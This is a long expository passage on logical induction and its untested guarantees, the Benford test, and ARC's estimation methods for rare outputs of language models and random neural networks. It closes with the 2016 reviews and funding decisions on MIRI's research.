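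Garrabrant and colleagues write that they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency. They give no running time for the algorithm because it depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries the prices. They expect a trade-off between the time needed to compute a day's prices and how quickly prices approach their limits, but leave its size as an open problem.

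More work on the algorithm could not produce a general timetable. Suppose a program took any sentence and any margin and returned a day after which the sentence's price, if it is a theorem, always stays above $1 minus the margin. Anyone could then determine whether a sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence, by running two searches side by side. One would search all possible proofs for a proof of the sentence. The other would go through the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, looking for a day after the deadline when the price is too low.

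If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for a missed deadline finds nothing because the price meets every deadline. If the sentence is not a theorem, it has no proof, and its limiting price is below $1. If that limit is 97 cents, for example, the price eventually stays below 99 cents, so it misses the deadline for a margin of 1/100 and the search for a missed deadline succeeds. One of the two searches always ends, and the one that ends shows whether the sentence is a theorem. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. So f cannot exist, for this algorithm or any other logical inductor.

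This argument excludes a timetable for all theorems at once. It does not exclude a bound on the errors of one algorithm on one sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state such a bound, but one follows from two of their lemmas. TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total, and the rest of the firm can lose at most $2, so the weighted gain of any single trader is less than $3. Since trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), its own gain is less than

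3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The trader in the proof of provability induction gains at least 10 cents on each theorem it buys. If it is tenth on the list and has a budget of $1, it can gain at most $6,144 (3 × 2^11), so it can complete at most 61,440 such purchases. The bound does not show when these purchases happen, and it does not count any mispriced theorems that the trader does not buy while it waits.

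Tenth place is also very optimistic. If TradingFirm lists programs in order of length, a program of 100 bits may have about 2^100 others ahead of it. The bound is then 2 raised to a 31-digit power, so no experiment could run long enough to violate it.

### Two logical inductors that disagree about Goldbach's conjecture

Two logical inductors can disagree about Goldbach's conjecture on a day, say day 10, when the deductive process has neither proved nor refuted it. Any logical inductor can be copied twice, with the conjecture's day 10 price set to 99 cents in one copy and 1 cent in the other. Both copies are still logical inductors, by closure under finite perturbations. A sceptic might call this a trick, because the copies agree from day 11 on and nobody would build a reasoner that way.

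But two ordinary runs of the algorithm can disagree just as much. The proof requires a list that includes every efficient trader at least once, in any order. Suppose the first trader on the list does nothing until day 10 and then, if the price p of Goldbach's conjecture is below 99 cents, orders 100 × (0.99 − p) shares in it. Suppose also that the next nine programs on the list never trade.

At a price of 98 cents, the trader orders one share, which gains 2 cents if the conjecture is true. The versions of this trader with different budgets have a combined weight of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so TradingFirm would gain 1 cent. On day 10 MarketMaker allows a gain of at most 2^−10 dollars, about a tenth of a cent. The firm would gain even more at any lower price, so MarketMaker must publish a price above 98 cents.

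If the list instead starts with a trader that sells 100 × (p − 0.01) shares whenever the price is above 1 cent, the same calculation shows that MarketMaker must publish a price below 2 cents. Both programs are logical inductors, and the theory gives no reason to reject either. Yet on day 10, one assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 98% and the other a probability below 2%, although both have received the same theorems as input.

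If arithmetic proves or refutes the conjecture, both prices converge to the correct value. Otherwise, the conjecture must be true but unprovable, because a false conjecture would have a counterexample that refutes it. In that case, each price has a limit strictly between $0 and $1, however many even numbers anyone checks, and no theorem requires the two limits to be equal.

The most specific result about the limiting price of a single unsettled sentence is a pair of inequalities that Garrabrant and colleagues call Occam bounds. If the axioms do not refute a sentence A, then

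P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A)),

where κ(A) is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A, and C is a positive constant. A matching inequality keeps the price of an unprovable sentence at least the same distance below 1. The theorem gives no value for C. If the shortest program that prints Goldbach's conjecture has 300 bits, the lower bound is less than C × 10^−90, so it hardly narrows the range of permitted credences.

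Considering a conjecture alongside related sentences, rather than in isolation, still doesn't let the theorems determine a credence for it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they study sequences because related sentences constrain each other's probabilities. For example, "This program prints 17 on input 32" belongs to one sequence in which the input varies and another in which the output varies, and a logical inductor learns the patterns in both. It could plausibly reach a sensible credence in Goldbach's conjecture in the same way, but each theorem applies only from some unknown place in a sequence onward, and the conjecture may come before that place.

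Garrabrant and colleagues say that their logical induction algorithm also has no obvious mechanism for concentrating on a question the user chooses, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

### Calibration needs endless questions and prompt answers

A single credence between 0 and 1 cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated, so a researcher would naturally pool the credences on many conjectures. But the calibration theorems require the weights on the sentences to add up to infinity, so they do not apply to a finite pool, whether it contains 50 conjectures or 5,000.

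Even over an endless series of questions, the theorem on recurring unbiasedness guarantees only that the average bias comes close to 0 infinitely often, not that it stays there. A bias of 30 percentage points after a million questions would not contradict it.

The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback gives a stronger guarantee, but only if each answer arrives before the next question. Digits of π meet this condition, because a researcher can compute each digit before asking about the next. Any infinite sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently and the axioms can settle also meets it, if the researcher counts a new sentence only after the answer to the last counted one has arrived.

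This could mean counting almost no conjectures. Fermat's last theorem took more than 350 years to prove. At that rate, counting one conjecture at a time would yield about three answers in a thousand years. The calibration theorems also exclude any conjecture that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and nobody has a general method for identifying such conjectures in advance.

The theorems also require a program that generates sentences forever, but a list of famous conjectures runs out. A program could instead go through polynomial equations one by one and generate the sentence that each has a solution in whole numbers. That list never ends, but the axioms neither prove nor disprove some of the sentences on it.

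The stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies applies even when answers arrive late. It counts a sequence as pseudorandom if the frequency of true sentences converges on selections spaced far enough apart for answers to arrive in between. For the blocks of sentences about the same digit of π, it gives a price of about 50 cents if no efficient method can predict the digits. However, a finite record cannot establish that a sequence is pseudorandom, so if a reasoner's credences turned out badly, the sequence might have contained a pattern.

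### What a finite version would need

To get a prediction about a finite record, someone would have to choose a list of traders, a last day and a maximum profit before seeing the reasoner's prices. The reasoner would fail if any trader on the list had gained more than the maximum in every world still plausible on the last day, without ever risking more than its budget.

The list could not include every efficient trader. Polynomial time limits only how fast a program's running time grows, so a program that stores the answers to the first 10,000 questions counts as efficient. Such a trader would make a large profit from any reasoner that was uncertain about those questions. Over infinitely many days it does no harm, because its stored answers run out. In a finite test it would be like Eells's bookie, who needs only to know a fact that the reasoner lacks, and passing the test would again require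 logical omniscience. A finite version must therefore leave out such traders or allow longer programs a larger profit, as the bound of 3 × 2^(k+b) does for traders further down the list.

The maximum profit must also allow for luck. Suppose the digits of π are treated as random, and a reasoner charges 10 cents for each of 10,000 claims that a particular digit is a 7. A trader that buys one share in each claim will break even on average, but the number of 7s has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so the trader will often be about $30 ahead or behind. If the maximum is $90, this reasoner would almost always pass, while one that charged 7 cents would lose about $300 and fail.

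With 100 digits, the standard deviation is 3, so the corresponding maximum profit is $9. The reasoner that charged 7 cents would lose only about $3 on average and usually pass. Experimenters therefore have to choose the number of questions and the maximum profit together.

These calculations are ordinary statistics and would be the same for a weather forecaster or a roulette wheel. The guarantees that someone could prove about a finite version would largely be results in online learning. This branch of computer science studies programs that predict one item at a time, receive the correct answer after each prediction, and are measured against a fixed set of other predictors called experts.

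For example, suppose a master program combines the forecasts of 1,024 experts. It starts by giving each expert equal weight, updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after every answer, and predicts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of answers is the simple average of the experts' probabilities for that sequence, so it is at least 1/1,024 of the best expert's. On a logarithmic score, where a 50% forecast loses one bit, the master program is never more than 10 bits behind the best expert, however many questions it has answered. The bound holds for any questions, mathematical or not, and a researcher can check it at any time.

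Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a prediction market to design a learning algorithm. They also say the framework is not specific to logic, since the "sentences" could be bits in a webcam image. If a finite version predicted digits of π well, that would be evidence that learning from a pool of traders works, but we would learn little about logical uncertainty in particular.

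A finite version would be closer to logical induction if it kept the rule that plausible worlds determine a trader's profit. A trader could then profit from different prices for A and "not not A" without knowing what A means, and before anyone had settled A. In the example with 1,024 experts, by contrast, a prediction counts only after its answer arrives. With the plausible-worlds rule, a researcher could test a reasoner on open conjectures today by checking whether its credences in a conjecture, its denial and its known consequences are consistent with one another. This test would measure coherence, as finite Dutch-book measures do, but not whether the credences were close to the truth.

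Even then, the finite version would be a separate hypothesis from the logical induction criterion. A logical inductor can fail any finite test, because its prices on the tested days can be anything, and a reasoner that passes may be exploitable later. An experiment could establish whether the method works on a practical scale. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch one near the end of their paper, in which researchers choose a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, use a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices, and see whether the prices come to follow logical patterns. They call this an empirical question that remains to be tested.

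## Attempts to compute with these theories

At least one person has run the logical induction algorithm. Alex Flint wrote *Logical induction in Python*, a public software package to accompany a guide for software engineers, and prioritized simplicity over speed. Each day the user gives the program a newly established sentence and a trader, and the program returns a price for every sentence the traders so far refer to. In one demonstration, a trader orders 8 − 10p shares in "Socrates is a man" at price p, buying or selling at most one share. The program tries one price after another and returns 4/5, at which the trader orders nothing.

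The full algorithm takes its traders from a list of all programs, most of which do nothing useful. Users of Flint's package supply the traders themselves, so they can put interesting ones first. After ten updates, the prices reflect ten hand-picked traders. The package shows how the subroutines work together, but it would produce a logical inductor only if someone kept adding traders forever, in a sequence that included every efficient trader.

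The program finds prices by brute force, which limits it to a handful of sentences. If it tried prices in steps of one cent, it would have 101 prices to try for one sentence, about a million combinations for three sentences and about 10^20 for ten. For each combination it has to calculate the trader's gain under every assignment of true and false, and ten sentences have 1,024 assignments. At a billion calculations a second, a computer could need more than three million years to find a single day's prices. Steps of one cent may also soon be too coarse, because the gain that MarketMaker allows halves every day and is below a ten-thousandth of a cent by day 20. Budgeter adds more work because it copies each trader's formula, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

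Flint's package includes an example with two updates. After the first, the price of "the sky is blue" is $1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is $0. A trader could sell a share in the first sentence, get a share in the second for free, and be at least $1 ahead whatever the colour of the sky. The criterion permits incoherent prices like these on finitely many days. After the second update, the prices are $0 and $1 respectively, which is coherent. The example shows that the code runs, but it does not score the prices against a set of answers.

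One web search that included Flint's name found no other implementation. The search did not cover toy versions or faster variants under other names, so it is only weak evidence that nobody else has run the algorithm.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), written a year before logical induction, proposed a test for any program that assigns credences to mathematical sentences. In many earlier theories, a program could revise its credence in a sentence forever, and only the value it converged to counted. Such a program can easily converge to 1 for every theorem, so the hard part is assigning credences to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The 2015 test instead requires a single answer within a time limit, which is closer to what an experimenter would need.

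The test is named after Benford's law, under which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). That probability is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. Their base-10 logarithms rise in equal steps of about 0.477, and the fractional parts of those logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. A number begins with 1 if this fractional part is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with 1.

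The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in which the number of 3s equals the second number. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. A program passes if its credence in "the nth number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows, and if it gives each answer in far less time than it would take to calculate the number.

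Nobody could carry out this test as an experiment. The first two numbers begin with 2 and 7, so the only two known answers are both "false", and nobody is likely ever to find more. No finite number of answers could settle the result anyway, because the test concerns a limit.

Passing is also too easy in one respect, because a programmer can simply write the number 0.30103 into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a generalised test, in which a program has to find the right probability for every sequence of sentences that looks like repeated tosses of the same biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern. Let a program that is k bits long select some of the sentences, and let r be the proportion of true sentences among the first m that it selects. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every such program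 and every m from 3 upwards,

|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the proportion of heads in random coin tosses strays from its long-run value. Unlike the definition of a pseudorandom sequence in logical induction, it limits the error at every finite m, but the limit is loose. With c = 1 and a 100-bit program, it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points after 10,000 sentences, which is no restriction, and about 1.7 points after 100 million. In practice c is also unknown.

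Their algorithm meets the generalised test by comparing a sentence with groups of similar sentences. Given sentence number N in a fixed list, it considers the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. To rate a probability P, it goes through pairs of short programs, X and Y, each of which picks out a group that contains the sentence. It looks at the sentences that belong to both groups and that a proof search has had time to settle. If there are Q of these and a proportion F of them are theorems, the penalty for the pair is the larger of

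the length of X, and |F − P| × √Q / (the length of Y × √(log log Q)).

To rate a probability P, the algorithm finds the X with the smallest penalty for each Y, then takes the largest of these penalties as the rating. It returns the P with the lowest rating.

This procedure can handle claims that belong to several groups with different rates of truth, such as the claim that a particular odd number near 10^100 is prime. If P is the rate among all numbers of that size, Y can pick out the odd numbers, where primes are twice as common, so P gets a large penalty unless X narrows the group further. If P is the rate among odd numbers and Y picks out all numbers, X can pick out the odd ones, and the penalty is small. The algorithm therefore gives smaller penalties to rates that reflect more of what a short program can find out.

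Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the generalised test, but they don't report running it. Their proof that it passes the original Benford test assumes that the sequence of huge numbers is an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀ 2, which nobody has proved. For the millionth sentence on the list, the algorithm's nested loops could make 10^24 passes, which would take about 30 million years at a billion passes a second.

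The paper ends with the question of whether a program can both pass the generalised test and have credences that become coherent in the limit. Logical induction combined very similar properties a year later.

### Other proposals on paper

No program can approximate the distribution that Hutter and colleagues proposed, so it could not have led to an experiment. Their work belongs to a line of research that did not require computability even in the limit, as Garrabrant and colleagues note.

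*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) describes a reasoner that a computer could in principle run. The reasoner divides its credence among a complete list of mutually exclusive kinds of world, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had shown how to construct. Some of these worlds contain hidden contradictions, and a reasoner counts as reasonable if it gives a world probability 0 only after refuting it. Logically equivalent statements can therefore have different probabilities for a time, as they can under Good's axiom. Huang also describes a game about which worlds are consistent, and suggests that a program could learn good credences by playing it against itself, as programs have learned chess and Go.

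The list of worlds is far too long for any computer. In Huang's example, the language has a single relation, "less than", and sentences that mention two individuals at a time. An individual either is or is not less than itself, which gives two cases. A second individual can relate to it in 2³ = 8 ways, and each of the eight may or may not occur, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of individual. Each kind may or may not exist, which makes 2^512 kinds of world, or about 10^154. Huang suggests shortening the list by ignoring some distinctions, and leaves implementing and testing the game to others.

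Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* contains definitions and pseudocode but no experiment, although its title suggests one. It describes a scheme in which an agent collects traders' predictions of what would follow from each action it might take, then rewards the traders for their predictions about the action it does take. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the scheme's predictions about the actions not taken would often be spurious.

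### The presumption of independence

Experiments came from a different approach to the same kind of uncertainty. Paul Christiano, who had written on logical uncertainty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2014, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general method for estimating mathematical quantities by deduction without a full proof. They started from the way mathematicians often treat two facts as independent until they see a reason why one should affect the other.

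The twin prime conjecture is a standard example. A number n near 10^100 is prime with probability about 1/230, and so is n + 2. If the two facts are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/230², or 1 in 53,000. In general the probability is about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many twin primes.

The same argument would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is wrong, because one number in each such pair is even. Taking this into account lowers that estimate but raises the one for twin primes. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, and so doubles the estimate. If n is not divisible by 3, n + 2 is more likely than usual to be divisible by 3, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes get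 smaller and smaller. The presumption of independence gives a first estimate that later arguments can revise, though none of these steps is a proof.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies this idea to software. Suppose a program raises an alarm only if three independent conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The alarm then goes off for one input in 10^18. A researcher can estimate the three rates from about three million random inputs, but would need about 10^18 to see a single alarm.

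*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, explicitly links this work to logical uncertainty. It defines subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power about an empirical or logical fact. For example, the gambler would assign a 50% chance to the trillionth digit of π being even. ARC conjectures that whenever an argument for such a guess fails, the failure has a structural reason that an improved argument can take into account.

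### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) turned the presumption of independence into a method whose accuracy they could measure. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and in their experiments it always chose the token with the highest score. They drew random inputs from a precisely defined distribution and asked how often the model would choose a particular token. The model's weights and the distribution determine the answer, so anyone who has both but doesn't know the answer is logically uncertain about it.

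They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion (2^32) inputs to measure the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 (2^16) runs of the model. In a random sample of that size, even a token with a probability of one in 100,000 will probably never appear. The measured probabilities were also inexact, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability could easily be wrong by half.

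ARC's new method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. The model represents each input as a list of 512 numbers just before it computes its scores. The method splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and combines every first part with every second part. A sample of 65,536 inputs yields about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the proportion of these in which the chosen token has the highest score.

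Its main rivals were two forms of importance sampling. These search for inputs that produce the rare token, sample from a distribution that favours such inputs, and reweight the results to correct for the change. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high loses about 1.4 points, and one ten times too low loses about 6.7.

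Both forms of importance sampling scored better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat a simple method that fitted a bell curve to the scores. The bell curve barely beat the best constant guess, which stood in for ordinary sampling. The presumption of independence was therefore useful, but searching for examples worked better. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the method because search cannot always work. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produced a given output would be infeasible, but treating the hash as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability.

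The ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Importance sampling often produced zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They tested the formula on tokens left out of the fit. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They introduce a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low.

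They also find that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let y = x². The two are uncorrelated, and the presumption of independence gives the combination x = 0, y = 1 a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, though it never occurs.

Their method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might estimate a probability of one in a million by using six steps, with one candidate in ten surviving each step. When high and low estimates were penalized about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When low estimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could win because it erred toward high estimates. Which method looks best therefore depends on the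 choice of loss, even when everyone agrees on the correct answers.

### Competing with random sampling

After these experiments, the ARC team turned to simpler networks with random weights, according to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC writes that it previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its estimates. Its new benchmark is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any type of network there is a deductive method at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, and the deductive method should do no worse in a comparable time. The method may use a short description of the network's structure as advice.

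The principle uses the word "mechanistic" where this account uses "deductive", and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that inputs it has not examined behave like those it has. The ARC overview illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2^30. Each number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average of these values. If the values of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to +20, sampling gives an estimate of 0.02. A mechanistic method starts by presuming that the values are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. It therefore estimates an average of 0 for the unchecked numbers, so the total of +20 changes its overall estimate by only 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002.

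The sampling estimate has a typical error of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is about 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003, from zero. The mechanistic estimate would then be about a thousand times closer to the true average than the sampling estimate. But mathematicians have not proved the independence assumption, and if it were badly wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be far worse than the sampling estimate. A computer can check the answer by factoring all the numbers.

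ARC could run experiments because its problems had three features that logical induction lacked. First, running a network on one input is a finite computation that takes a known amount of compute. Second, the quantity to estimate is a single number, which researchers can determine almost exactly with a much larger sample. Third, anyone can run random sampling with the same amount of compute as a new method and see clearly which is more accurate. A computer can also check predictions of the digits of π, but they don't allow such a clear comparison because a constant credence of 10% is already very hard to beat.

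Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for multilayer perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. These are simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces every negative number with 0. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and the task was to estimate a given network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

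For a single unit, deduction is more accurate than sampling. If the unit's input follows the standard bell curve and it replaces negative numbers with 0, calculus gives an average output of exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 sampled inputs is typically off by about 0.06. The exact calculation is intractable for a large network, so Wu and colleagues pass a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary is made up of cumulants, which are the means, then the covariances, then higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. Dropping all cumulants above a chosen order K makes the method approximate but keeps the computation manageable.

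Their analysis predicts that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units in a layer. Experiments on networks with up to 256 units per layer closely matched the prediction once n was large. When the team removed two corrections that the analysis required, the error stopped falling with n. Logical induction does not allow this kind of check, because its theorems give no rate at which errors must shrink.

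In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect that wider networks would restore the advantage, but they don't know whether any such method can match sampling as depth increases without limit. They compared the methods by operations rather than time, and their programs spent most of their running time on steps that account for a small part of the operation count.

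The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold and compared the results with estimates from about 5,700 random samples, which took a similar amount of computation. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method's error was still below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

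Trained networks remain much harder to analyze, because training gives the weights a structure that the calculation for random weights ignores. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC hopes to record the structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator as advice. In its 2026 overview, ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example and calls continued failure a potential "huge red flag".

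All these experiments scored estimates of averages and frequencies. None checked credences in individual mathematical claims for coherence or calibration. Even in the work on language models, the model only supplied the mathematical problem, and a separate algorithm estimated the answer.

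## Aims, timing and the dispute over missing experiments

ARC's researchers chose problems on which they could score competing methods. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an exact definition of good reasoning about logical facts. They write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out.

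### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. It considers every program that could produce the sequence, gives a program of k bits a starting weight of about 2^−k, and discards a program as soon as it prints a wrong digit. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only two programs remain. One has 10 bits and alternates forever, while the other has 20 bits and prints these ten digits followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the predictor assigns a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, to a 0 coming next.

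Like the master program that combined 1,024 experts, the predictor has a fixed limit on its total loss. The limit is about k bits if a k-bit program produces the sequence. But nobody can carry out the full calculation, because no general method can determine which programs will ever print another digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the theory was useful anyway, because its basic pattern of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that logical induction will supply a similar pattern for programs that must respect logical relations between claims. They also expect theorists to be able to use it immediately. Theoretical models in economics and game theory often assume logically omniscient agents, which logical inductors could replace. This use requires only a proof that logical inductors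 exist, so an experiment would add nothing.

The comparison suggests only that an ideal nobody can run may share a pattern with methods that work. It doesn't show that the ideal led anyone to those methods, since engineers can build a neural network without having heard of Solomonoff. Methods that combine experts earned their reputation by predicting real data well, and logical induction has no practical counterpart with such a record.

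### What reviewers asked in 2016

In 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2016), the reviewers included seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, also took part.

Logical induction was still unpublished, so most of the reviewers never saw it. They read earlier papers, including one about credences that respect known logical relations and another about credences that match observed frequencies. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, thought neither paper especially compelling by itself. He found it interesting that the simplest methods for reaching the two goals seemed incompatible, and that attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

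One professor's objections to the paper on logical relations also apply to logical induction. In reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the professor argued that someone who must make a decision soon, and so consults the algorithm after a short run, can't know how close the current credence is to its final value. The professor suspected that no program could compute this. The algorithm's running time also grew roughly as 2^(2^n), which is about 10^308 steps for n = 10.

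Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Earlier ideal theories of induction were uncomputable, and even they did not cover mathematical conjectures, so he considered it progress to find an algorithm that a computer could run in principle, however slowly.

Other reviewers doubted that logic would matter much. One adviser, commenting on a MIRI paper about programs that reason about their own proofs, expected future AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. Another thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then find out by experiment how reliable they were.

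Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He argued that any general AI, whatever its design, will face questions it has no time to work out fully, and that its designers will need a theory for handling them. MIRI studied logical sentences because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Soares added that heuristics which approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either.

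This reply answers the charge that MIRI expected AI systems to be theorem provers, but it leaves open whether a theory of ideal credences describes anything a trained system does. The most capable general systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, but both the advisers and Soares expected this, so it does not settle the disagreement.

One adviser asked for almost exactly the kind of test that is missing. The adviser wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not", and thought limits at infinity were the wrong concern. The adviser thought a well-calibrated system could be perfectly safe even if it failed to notice a pattern. But a system that meets the paper's definition could claim certainty without proof today, as long as more computing time would correct the claim.

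The adviser's example of good research was a correction to Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards how valuable each action is. The program's estimates contain errors, and it relies on the highest one, which is likely to be too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. The correction, called double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. It chooses the action with one set and reads its value from the other, so an overestimate in the first set does not inflate the value. Researchers could measure the overestimation, remove its cause and see performance improve.

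Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus, but he thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do such work and MIRI would add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. This is the most direct evidence that the lack of experiments was partly a choice. MIRI left the study of fixed systems to machine learning researchers, who had no particular reason to test MIRI's theory.

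### What the funder decided

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research, and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

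The cool reception is weaker evidence against the research than it looks. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Soares, for example, had given a 60% chance that outside reviewers would be lukewarm about the paper on logical relations. If good work is about as likely as bad work to get a lukewarm review, the funder can learn little from one.

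A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction. It remained sceptical on balance after considering its advisers' arguments, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It cited no experimental result as a reason for either grant.

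### Nothing to question in 2016

Experimenters in 2016 also had nothing suitable to test, because no general computer system could take an arbitrary mathematical claim and return a sensible credence. A theorem prover returned a proof or ran out of time, and a computer algebra program returned an answer to a calculation. A researcher could train a program to predict one kind of fact, such as whether a number is prime, but that program could not have given a useful prediction about Goldbach's conjecture. The experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues sketched therefore began with building a small market of traders instead of testing an existing system.

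Large language models removed this obstacle. Anyone can now give a model a conjecture, its negation and a few of its consequences, and ask for the probability of each. A few recent papers that test language models for consistency cite logical induction.

Timing is only part of the explanation, though, because researchers in 2016 could still have scored human mathematicians for calibration and coherence.

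### Where the research went next

MIRI's own interests also led it away from measurement. In May 2016, before the logical induction paper appeared, it announced a second research programme, on safe systems descended from current machine learning methods. MIRI later described the logical induction criterion as a way to understand "idealized reasoning under resource limitations". It also reported separate work by Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, on a Bayesian theory of approximation algorithms. In autumn 2016 Soares wrote that progress on logical uncertainty had already produced new ideas in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

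Decision theory needs credences in logical claims because an agent may be a program. Suppose two copies of the same program play a game once, and each must cooperate or defect. Each copy might reason that if it cooperates, the other will too, and if it defects, so will the other. But a deterministic program does only one of these things, so one of the two suppositions contradicts a fact of arithmetic. To compare its options, the agent has to reason sensibly about what would follow from a logical falsehood.

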